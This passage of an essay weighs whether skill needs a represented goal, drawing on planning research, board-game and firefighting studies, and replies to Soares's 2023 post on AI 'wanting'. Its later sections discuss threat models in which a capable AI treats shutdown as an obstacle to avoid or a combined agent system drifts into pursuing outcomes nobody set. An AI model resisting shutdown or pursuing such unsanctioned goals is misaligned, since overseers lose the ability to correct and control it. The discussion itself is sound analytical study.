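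Suppose instead that she still likes cake, but builders have rerouted the corridors so that the left one leads to the soup and the right one to the cake. She discovers this when someone lets her into each corridor through a side entrance. If she plans, she combines this with what she knows about the doors and goes right. If she uses the third method, she goes left and gets soup, because *M* still connects the left door with the cake. She learns *M* by slightly correcting the entries for each place as she leaves it. Her walks began at the side entrances, so they corrected the entries for the corridors but not those for the doors.

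| Situation | Stored values | Successor representation | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing has changed | Left | Left | Left |
| Cake has become worthless | Left (wrong) | Right | Right |
| The corridors have swapped | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) | Right |

The successor representation can't handle every new goal either. It records where she usually ends up, which depends on the choices she usually makes. If a side exit in the right-hand corridor leads to a garden that she has never visited, *M* for the right door and the garden is zero. Even if she put something she badly wanted in the garden, she would still ignore it when choosing a door by this method.

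### What people do when an action leads somewhere new

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a laboratory task with the same structure as the two doors. Participants see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. Then they see the sequences again, starting from the second picture. In one condition, only the rewards have changed places. In the other, the third pictures have changed places along with their rewards. Finally, participants choose between the two first pictures, which they haven't seen since the change. In both conditions, a perfect planner would realise that the picture that used to be worse is now the better choice. Someone using the successor representation would get it right only in the first condition.

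People seem to share this weakness to some extent. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Ida Momennejad and colleagues showed in 2017 that people have difficulty when the links between states change, or when they need to choose differently at a later step. Momennejad and colleagues called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". Their finding makes it risky to infer from someone's response to a change in reward that they are planning. It doesn't prove that people store anything like *M*, since a planner who remembered the new links poorly would make similar mistakes.

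An agent can therefore be sensitive to its goal without searching. An agent with the successor representation can respond immediately to many goals, as long as it has learned where its actions lead, whereas the thermostat with a dial controls only one quantity. A commander who hears that a building is empty could change his order immediately, without comparing options or imagining how either order would turn out, and he would still be representing a goal. The fielder's steady-tangent rule does not let him adjust to a new goal in this way.

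The method works best for a new aim in familiar surroundings. It wouldn't have helped at the pumping station, where the aim was clear but the local crews had no experience of what their actions would lead to.

### Playing a game for the first time

People who start a new game are in a milder version of this position. They know the aim from the rules but have no experience of where the moves lead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 1,000 people with 121 board games, almost all of which were new to them. The games were variants of noughts and crosses, in which two players place pieces on a grid and try to make a row. They differed in the size of the board, the length of the row, the number of pieces a player could place at the start, and what counted as winning. In some games only diagonal rows counted, and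 in others the first player to complete a row lost.

One group of 238 people judged how the games would turn out without playing them. They had to think about each game for at least a minute, and could try out moves on an empty board. They then estimated how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. The researchers used these answers to calculate the first player's expected payoff, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. For example, someone who expects a draw 20% of the time, and expects the first player to win three quarters of the other games, predicts a payoff of 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4.

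Collins and colleagues compared these judgements with a model that they call the Intuitive Gamer. For every empty square, it calculates

*V* = 2<sup>*a*</sup> + 2<sup>*b*</sup> + 2<sup>1 − *d*</sup>

Here *a* is the length of the row that the player would have after moving to a square, and *b* is the length of the row that the opponent would have had by taking the same square, minus a half because people tend to put attack before defence. The half is not subtracted if the move blocks an immediate win, and a winning move adds one to *a*. Only rows that could still become winning rows count. The distance from the centre, *d*, runs from 0 to 1. The model picks each square with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*V*</sup>, so it strongly favours squares with a higher *V*.

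Suppose four in a row wins, and two squares are equally far from the centre. The first would give the player three in a row, and the second would stop the opponent from getting three. Leaving out the centre term, which is the same for both, the first scores 2³ + 2<sup>−0.5</sup> = 8.7 and the second scores 2⁰ + 2<sup>2.5</sup> = 6.7, so the model is about eight times as likely to choose the first. A square that completes a winning row scores more than 32, so the model almost always chooses it.

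The model looks only one step ahead, evaluating what each move would achieve immediately without accounting for the opponent's reply. It still represents a goal, because *a* and *b* depend on the rules for winning. If only diagonal rows count, a horizontal row adds nothing, and the model chooses differently without any practice. To evaluate a whole game, it plays about six games against itself using this one-step method and counts the results.

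The other models use different players to simulate the games. Collins and colleagues also compared the judgements with the results of perfect play, for the 78 games where they could estimate them:

| Who or what judges the game | Agreement with people's judgements (*R*²) | Right about the result of perfect play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.82, between two halves of the group | 69% |
| Model looking one step ahead | 0.81 | 75% |
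| Model looking about five steps ahead | 0.65 | 92% |
| Model with a very large search | 0.60 | 91% |
| Model moving at random | 0.47 | 57% |

The one-step model predicts people's average judgements about as well as the noise in the data allows, and the deeper model examined about 500 times as many positions per move. But the table also shows that people lose accuracy by thinking this way. Their judgements were a better guide to perfect play than random games would have been, but a much worse one than the models that searched further.

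The goal terms are important too. The model fitted people's payoff judgements less well when Collins and colleagues removed the term for the player's own row, the term for blocking, or both. For comparison, the *R*² of the random player, which has no goal, is 0.34 lower than that of the full model.

Decisions about whether to accept an opponent's offer of a draw give a more direct measure. The full model assigned a typical probability of 57% to the decisions people made. This fell to 54% without the blocking term and to 53% without the term for the player's own row, which is no better than the result for the random player. These differences are small, and a coin toss would give 50%, but they suggest that people were considering their own chances of winning.

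In another experiment, 302 people played new games against each other, once each, immediately after reading the rules. The one-step model predicted their moves better than the deeper model or random play, and again it did much worse without either goal term. Most players were closest to the one-step model, but some played more like the deeper model and others nearly at random.

### What novices can show about experts

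An earlier report on the judgement experiments, *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (Zhang, Collins and colleagues, 2024), found an even better fit (*R*² = 0.86) using a version of the model that often stops its imagined games before they end. Judging by the number of participants, both reports probably used the same people, so this isn't an independent confirmation. In the later study, Collins and colleagues dropped the tenth of the judgements for each game that were furthest from everyone else's, so the model describes typical judgements, and some people may have reached theirs quite differently.

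The participants were novices, and the games were simple and similar to ones they knew. Most had played noughts and crosses, and many had some experience of Connect 4. Extending a row, blocking an opponent and staying near the centre help in all such games, so participants may have already known these strategies. By the standards used for the fires, the games were new instances of a known type or new combinations of known parts. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the games were new only within a familiar genre, and they don't know whether the model would extend to chess or Go, let alone to other kinds of games.

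Within those limits, the study helps to separate having a goal from searching deeply for a way to reach it. The novices seem to have used the goal from their first move while barely looking ahead. People who played the four-in-a-row game looked further ahead with practice. At least in games like these, the aim seems to be there from the start and the deeper search comes later. The novices also fit a weak form of step 3 of the argument from obstacles. They judged the results of their moves against a target, but they considered only immediate results and relied on rough signs of progress.

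### Changing an expert's aim

None of the field studies of fire commanders, pilots and naval officers described so far changed an expert's aim while keeping the scene the same. The nearest evidence is the officer at the ordinary house fire, who told the interviewers that he might have attacked from the back if nobody had been inside. A researcher could turn his remark into an experiment in a fire simulator:

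1. Experienced officers command a series of simulated fires with their usual priorities, so that the researcher knows which orders they normally give.
2. They then see a new fire. Half of them hear that the usual priorities apply. The others hear that something unusual matters most, such as keeping one room undisturbed because it contains evidence of a murder. The building, the smoke and the flames are identical for both groups.
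3. The simulation stops as soon as an officer gives the first order, so nobody can learn from its results.
4. Afterwards, the researcher checks that the officers understood and believed what they heard.

The aim has to be unusual. Officers often deal with empty buildings, so "nobody is inside" could cue another prototype with its own typical action. To check how unusual each aim is, officers outside the experiment could rate how often they had come across it, without knowing how the participants had responded.

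If the officers with the unusual aim gave the usual order anyway, their response would count as a habit, provided they knew that it would damage the evidence and that another order was better. If they gave a more suitable order, they would be acting on a represented goal. How quickly they gave it would help show whether they had searched for it. The researcher would have to compare them with officers who had heard an equally surprising but irrelevant fact, since absorbing the news takes time. A quick change of order would make slow, conscious planning unlikely, but it couldn't rule out look-ahead too fast to notice.

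A second version could keep the usual priorities but change where an action leads. For example, officers might learn that a brick wall now blocks the passage between the back door and the stairs. An officer who relied on stored consequences might still send a crew to the back door, while one who planned the route would not. Together, the two versions would distinguish all three ways of choosing, much as the picture sequences do in the laboratory.

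Chess would make a cheaper test. A researcher could show masters ordinary positions and give them five seconds to choose a move that would help them lose as quickly as possible. Unlike the chess network in the Horde experiment, the masters would know that their objective had changed. If they found suitable losing moves in time, those moves are unlikely to have come from a habit of playing winning moves. The result would be of limited use for understanding decisions at fires, because chess players always know where their moves lead.

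## Whether the evidence refutes the claim or moves the search

Nobody seems to have run either experiment, so the available evidence on the argument from obstacles comes from studies done for other purposes. Much of it fits three accounts of skill. In the first, skilled people don't need to represent a goal at all. In the second, the search took place earlier, during past experience or training. In the third, people search less as they gain experience but still represent the goal. These accounts overlap, since a response that needs no goal now may exist because of an earlier search. But they differ on whether a goal is guiding the person now, and predictions about AI depend on that.

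### Skill without represented ends

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI research, held that skilled people respond directly to what a situation calls for. On his account, a tennis player in a rally feels that her position is slightly wrong and moves to correct it, without picturing the result she wants. Her correction is similar to that of the fielder who keeps the tangent rising steadily.

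Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described a test in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Julio Kaplan, an International Master, played chess at about five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own. One player is weak evidence, and in the research Kuperwajs and colleagues review, counting backwards hurt experts more than novices. The adding also interfered only with deliberate search. Kaplan was trying to win throughout, so the test doesn't show how he would have responded if told to start losing halfway through a game.

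Dreyfus also accepted that people deliberate when skilled activity breaks down. He could therefore agree with Soares about the pumping station, but they would disagree about how much of competent life resembles that case.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, made a narrower claim in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). A canoeist above a set of rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then work over to the right. Once in the rapids, she responds to the current and largely drops the plan, which was useful because it put her in a good position to use her skills. The example counts against the idea that a plan controls each movement, but the canoeist's goal still affects how she paddles. She wants to reach the bottom, and she would paddle differently if she wanted to land on one of the rocks.

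A computer program gives the view better support, because its designers know what it contains. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays a video game called Pengo without needing an explicit model of the world. According to Spector's *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide. Pengi identifies things by their part in the current activity, such as the block that the penguin is pushing or the bee on the other side of that block, instead of keeping a map with a name for each bee. This lets it use a single rule for any bee and any block.

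The purpose is already part of these descriptions. Pengi treats a bee as a target because its designers built it to attack bees, and they would presumably have to write new rules if the aim were to keep bees alive. Although its aim never changes and every arrangement of ice consists of the same few kinds of object, Pengi therefore seems to cope with endless new arrangements without a represented end, contrary to step 3.

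In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman recalled that he and several other researchers had independently realised in 1985 that activity doesn't require plans and doesn't necessarily benefit from them. Pengi supports this for games like Pengo, but it provides little evidence about cases like tank 91, where nobody had the right rules to write down.

### A response for every situation

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed doing all the search in advance. A planner works out what a robot should do in whatever situation arises, so the robot only has to check which situation it is in. If someone sabotages its work, the robot doesn't need a new plan, because the *universal plan* already includes a response to the damage.

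Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that the table of responses must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. Suppose a situation consists of 30 features, each of which is either present or absent. There are then

2<sup>30</sup> = 1,073,741,824

possible situations. Someone who met a new one every minute, day and night, would need more than 2,000 years to meet them all. A phone could store a table of that size, but 60 features would make the table a billion times larger. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to do some inference on the spot: "to look, to think, and only then to leap".

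A commander with 23 years' experience can't have stored a separate response for every combination of smoke, wind, building and people, because there are too many. He must generalise, but that doesn't mean he searches. The rule "if the roof is about to collapse, get everyone off" applies whatever the other 29 features are, so it covers half the table, or 536,870,912 situations. A list of 30 such rules, checked in order of urgency and ending with a default action, covers the whole table. The take-the-best heuristic saves effort in much the same way.

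Short lists work only if the right responses follow a pattern. With two possible actions, there are 2<sup>1,073,741,824</sup> tables, and descriptions *n* bits long can specify at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them. Almost every table therefore needs a description of about a billion bits. Ginsberg's argument is strong for tables without a pattern, but heat, smoke and damaged roofs go together in regular ways, which is why experience helps a fire commander.

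The agent may not need to search even when every feature matters. Suppose the right action depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. Changing any one feature then changes the answer, so if-then rules that only check for particular features would need a separate rule for each situation. But a program can count the features in 30 steps. The counting is inference on the spot, as Ginsberg required, and it doesn't involve predicting the results of any action or comparing them with a goal. Ginsberg's conclusion is therefore weaker than step 3.

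In his reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) described the matter as the usual trade-off in computing between time and space. A universal plan stores responses for *classes* of situations, which takes more memory but saves time when the robot has to act. He found both extremes undesirable and argued only for using more memory.

Chapman complained that Ginsberg had misdescribed Pengi. Ginsberg had noted that Agre and Chapman, unlike Schoppers, claimed only to approximate a universal plan, but he thought the same criticism applied to them. Chapman denied this and built Blockhead, a program similar to Pengi. According to *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Blockhead efficiently solved the "fruitcake problem", Ginsberg's example of something universal plans couldn't feasibly do. This shows that a problem that is hard for a table may be easy for a program that attends only to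 what matters at the moment, though one solved problem doesn't refute a general claim about how tables grow.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than their titles suggest. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. A system that uses the second kind can, like Soar, use a stored answer when it has one and work one out when it doesn't.

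Later mathematical work supports this compromise. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, proved that universal plans that are both small and fast can't satisfy even a weak standard of completeness, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Small and fast here mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But *On the Size of Reactive Plans* adds that the difficulty disappears if the plan may be very large, because it can then be a complete table, or very slow, because it can then run a planner at every step.

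These results concern general classes of planning problems, including very hard ones. They don't show that fighting house fires is one of the hard ones, or that a competent expert has to be complete, which the officers at the pumping station were not.

Soares made a similar argument in an earlier comment, which a reader quoted under his 2023 post. He wrote that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance, so he called reasoners "a way of compressing plans". For example, if a biologist runs 20 experiments, each with three possible results, and chooses each experiment based on the results so far, a complete plan would have to cover 3<sup>20</sup> = 3,486,784,401 sequences of results. If she thinks as she goes, she only has to deal with the 20 results she gets.

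Schoppers's reply applies too, because many different results might call for the same next experiment. But Soares added that a surprising result can make a scientist reorganise her ideas. Nobody can write a rule in advance for a class of results they don't know exists. This is a better argument for thinking on the spot than the size of the table, and it also better fits the trouble at tank 91.

### What could count against the claim

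A defender of the argument can answer any example of unplanned skill by saying that the search happened earlier. This is true of the chess network that learned from Stockfish's estimates, and plausible for a commander who has been to hundreds of fires. For the digger wasp, the defender can point to natural selection. But since every living thing has a history of selection, no example of competence in a person or animal could count against a claim stated this loosely. The claim is then only that something, at some time, favoured responses that worked. Since the only other explanation for reliable competence is luck, hardly anyone would deny this.

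The claim is testable only if its defender says which search produced the response, what situations it covered and what it was selecting for. The explanation then predicts that performance should get worse in situations the search didn't cover, and that the response should keep serving the old aim if the aim changes. Researchers can test both predictions on the chess networks, but testing them on fire commanders is harder because nobody has a complete record of what a commander has seen and thought.

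The stronger claim is that competence in new domains requires a represented end now. A result would count against it if it met three conditions:

- people who didn't know how the system had performed judged that the situations fitted no type in its earlier experience;
- the system still did well in them, by a standard that the researchers had set beforehand;
- when the aim changed, the system kept acting as before until it had been retrained, although it had received clear notice of the change.

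None of the human studies meets all three conditions. The local officers at the pumping station had a new problem, but they didn't do well at its hardest part. Experts who did well without apparent search mostly faced new instances or new combinations of familiar things, and the aim stayed the same. The field evidence therefore neither refutes the stronger claim nor gives it much support.

The third condition also reveals a gap in the argument, because a new situation is different from a new aim. A robot with a universal plan for stacking boxes can handle any number of new arrangements without needing to represent the goal of stacking them, if its rules generalise well enough. It needs more than those rules only if someone wants the boxes in a row instead.

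A defender can repair the argument by pointing out that long tasks keep producing new aims. The captain at the pumping station went there to fight a fire and soon needed salt and gravel to block a ditch. The parent whose car won't start needs a mechanic. Doing such tasks well requires taking up subgoals outside the original job and acting on them without practice. This supports a represented end much better than novelty alone does, and it is compatible with very little search. The lieutenant at the overpass considered only four pieces of equipment, and the novices in the new board games barely looked past their next move. Of the three accounts, these cases best fit the one in which search shrinks while the end stays represented.

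Which account is right matters a great deal for AI. Soares expects a capable machine to treat an attempt to switch it off as an obstacle, because it couldn't reach its target afterwards. If all of the machine's search happened during training, it has no current objective that could produce a subgoal of avoiding shutdown. It might still resist if training had rewarded something similar, and its stored responses might do harm in situations they don't suit. But one would have to predict this from its training rather than from its general competence.

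If a system represents its goal, someone who knows that goal and what the system knows about the world can make more far-reaching predictions, including about subgoals that nobody has ever seen it pursue. These predictions still depend on the system connecting the subgoal to the goal. An agent that relied only on a successor representation would ignore the garden it had never visited, and it might also fail to see the use of disabling a switch.

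### The queen that comes out early

An observer can easily see a goal in a system that doesn't represent one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of one chess program said of a rival program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Dennett pointed out that the program represented many things explicitly, but nothing in it corresponded to a belief or goal about bringing the queen out. The tendency came from other parts of the program working together.

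Dennett's account doesn't specify those parts, but it's easy to imagine some that would produce this behavior. Suppose a program scores positions higher when its pieces have more possible moves. After each side has moved its king's pawn two squares, White's queen has four possible moves from its starting square. If it moves to h5, on the edge of the board, it has 13 on White's next turn. The program will rate this move highly, although it's often bad chess, and an observer may say that the program wants its queen out.

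The description will be right for most openings. To test whether the program has a goal of bringing its queen out, a researcher could set up a position in which doing so would leave White with fewer moves. A program with that goal would bring the queen out anyway, but the program that counts moves would not. That program also has no setting for the queen, so a programmer who wanted to change how it plays the queen would have to change how it values freedom of movement, which would also affect its knights and bishops.

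Dennett didn't conclude that the designer was mistaken, because in his view a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour reliably enough. This is close to Soares's behaviourist definition of wanting. The example is a problem only if someone infers a mechanism from a successful description and then uses that mechanism to predict behaviour in a very different situation. Similarly, "He wanted to save the building" may predict a fire commander's orders at a hundred fires and fail at the first one where saving the building requires something unusual.

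### Goals supplied and goals carried

Step 4 is that the target has to stay fixed while the actions change. This is true of any task that takes many steps, but something outside the agent can keep the target fixed. People fighting a fire can see that it still needs putting out. A written order or a manager who comes round every morning can also remind people of the goal. Step 5, that the agent carries its objective from one obstacle to the next, therefore doesn't follow from step 4.

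| Case | Where the goal comes from | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer who recognises a search and rescue | The scene | A different scene |
| Language model that someone asks for a plan | The prompt | A different prompt |
| Program that repeats an objective to a language model at every step | The person who set up the program | Editing the objective |
| Smokejumper trying to survive a fire | The man himself | Very little |

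The first three may all represent a goal while they act. If a user asks a language model for a cheap route instead of a fast one, and it gives a suitable answer without further training, it passes the same kind of test as a rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food. This makes the model goal-directed on that occasion, but it doesn't show that the model has any aim of its own that would persist after the next prompt.

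Telling the two kinds of goal apart requires a different test from the one for habits. A researcher could give a system a series of unrelated tasks and look for a preference that appears in all of them but in none of the instructions. She could also withdraw an instruction in the middle of a task. If the instruction was the only source of the goal, the system should stop or take up any new goal it is given. If it keeps working towards the old goal, or returns to it when it can, something inside the system is maintaining that goal. This might only be a habit of finishing what it started, so she would also have to check whether it finds new ways to reach the goal.

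People get some goals from the scene and bring others with them. In the apartment fire, the captain's goal changed when he saw flames in the stairwell, so the scene probably supplied it. But that goal presumably served a wish to protect people, which he brought to every fire. Interviews about single incidents can't show how much such a wish contributes to the choice of action, because it would be the same in all of them.

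### Replies to Soares

Commenters on Soares's 2023 post argued largely about where goals come from. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when someone asked them to achieve X. If that counts as wanting X, the user can change what the system wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on a kind of wanting that people can't easily control or test for. Christiano called Soares's argument a "semantic motte and bailey", meaning that Soares defended an easily accepted claim but relied on a more ambitious one.

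Christiano expected future systems that get high reward in many different contexts to be especially likely to want reward, or something that regularly goes along with it. He thought this tendency would grow with competence, but he didn't see a special connection with long tasks. On his view, evidence about the danger has to come from how developers train a system and how it behaves across contexts, not just from its ability to finish a large project.

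Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, answered that wanting comes in degrees and that language models with suitable prompts and supporting programs already want things to some extent. He also said that the post was about whether wanting goes with the ability to do long tasks, and that whether people could see and control those wants was a separate question for later. This is a reasonable defence of the post's title, but he also concedes most of what Christiano was asking for, because the link between wanting and long tasks then gives no reason to expect a hidden or uncontrollable goal.

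Another defender of Soares pointed out that Soares had never claimed a system must want the particular thing it is working on. The defender argued that a person can answer a question about how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, but she probably answers because of some other goal, and a machine good enough at hard and varied questions would probably have other goals too. This is obviously true of people, but extending it to machines assumes that skill at working out cause and effect comes with a standing goal, which Christiano disputed.

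One commenter asked why nobody could use a reasoner one step at a time. Suppose an AI has to complete a six-month project, and during training a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. The AI might learn to pursue good ratings for the next hour rather than the success of the project. The commenter admitted that such an AI might perform worse than one trained on final results, but thought it at least unclear that it would perform much worse. He added that corporations often achieve long-term aims even though the parts that do the work don't share them. Someone replied that corporations work because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. Both can be right, because an employee may want to please the boss without caring about the company's ten-year plan.

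Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, applied the same idea to the language-model agents of 2023. People gave these agents their long-term aims through prompts and programs, and could read the intermediate goals in the text that the models produced. An agent could then achieve a long-term result without caring about the long term itself, as an employee can for a manager who does. Greenblatt said that this would no longer be assured if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, rather than from imitating people or from what engineers had built around the model. Developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, so his description is a poor guide to the agents of 2026.

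Another commenter described how a combined system might become dangerous, though he doubted it would, even if the language model inside it never had a goal about the outside world. As problems get harder, letting the system deal with more obstacles on its own becomes more efficient, so people keep giving it more power to act. The whole system may end up pursuing an outcome that is not a goal of any of its parts, and examining the model alone would not reveal the problem.

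Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked Soares for predictions that could turn out wrong, and made some of his own. He expected AI to be able to do things like write books with foreshadowing without having a general goal that it kept across situations. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI could write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a randomly chosen novel from an American bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He also predicted that by then someone would have made a new defence of views like Soares's.

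The bet depended on the word "tool-like", which Turner said he didn't know how to define in a way Soares would accept. Another commenter thought this was almost the whole disagreement and would take several scientific advances to settle. Turner proposed letting people judge instead, for example by polling researchers on how strongly a system seemed to want things. But Dennett's queen shows how such a poll could go wrong. A better bet would have specified the tests in advance, such as whether a preference persists across unrelated tasks after the instructions have changed. Without such tests, no one could tell from a successful AI novelist which side was right.

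Eli Tyre accepted the argument for tasks that keep running into obstacles, but doubted it for design. Tyre thought a large enough network might turn a specification for a rocket into a design in one pass, as an expert produces a chess move. Human engineers would do the reorienting by reviewing the result, perhaps building a prototype, noticing what they had left out of the specification and asking for a new design. As Tyre understood Yudkowsky's view, design itself consists of trying an idea, seeing it fail and changing it, in the mind or in the workshop, so it has the same structure as getting past obstacles. Tyre found this less convincing as language models improved, because training might give them intuitions good enough to replace this trial and error.

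Chess gives some support to both views. Networks can make very strong moves without a search program, but in every pair that Ruoss and colleagues compared, the player with search was much stronger. Nobody can supply billions of correctly rated rockets for a network to learn from, as was done with chess moves. Developers have also found it worthwhile to have language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which suggests that answering in a single pass isn't the easiest way to solve hard problems.

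A single pass through a network may also involve goals. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, LessWrong users habryka and dxu compared a single pass with the brain, which can also do only a limited amount of computation in any short period, even though people pursue goals for years. Tyre's engineer might therefore use a goal in every pass. But if that goal came with the specification and the next specification could replace it, the engineer would still have no goal of its own to defend.
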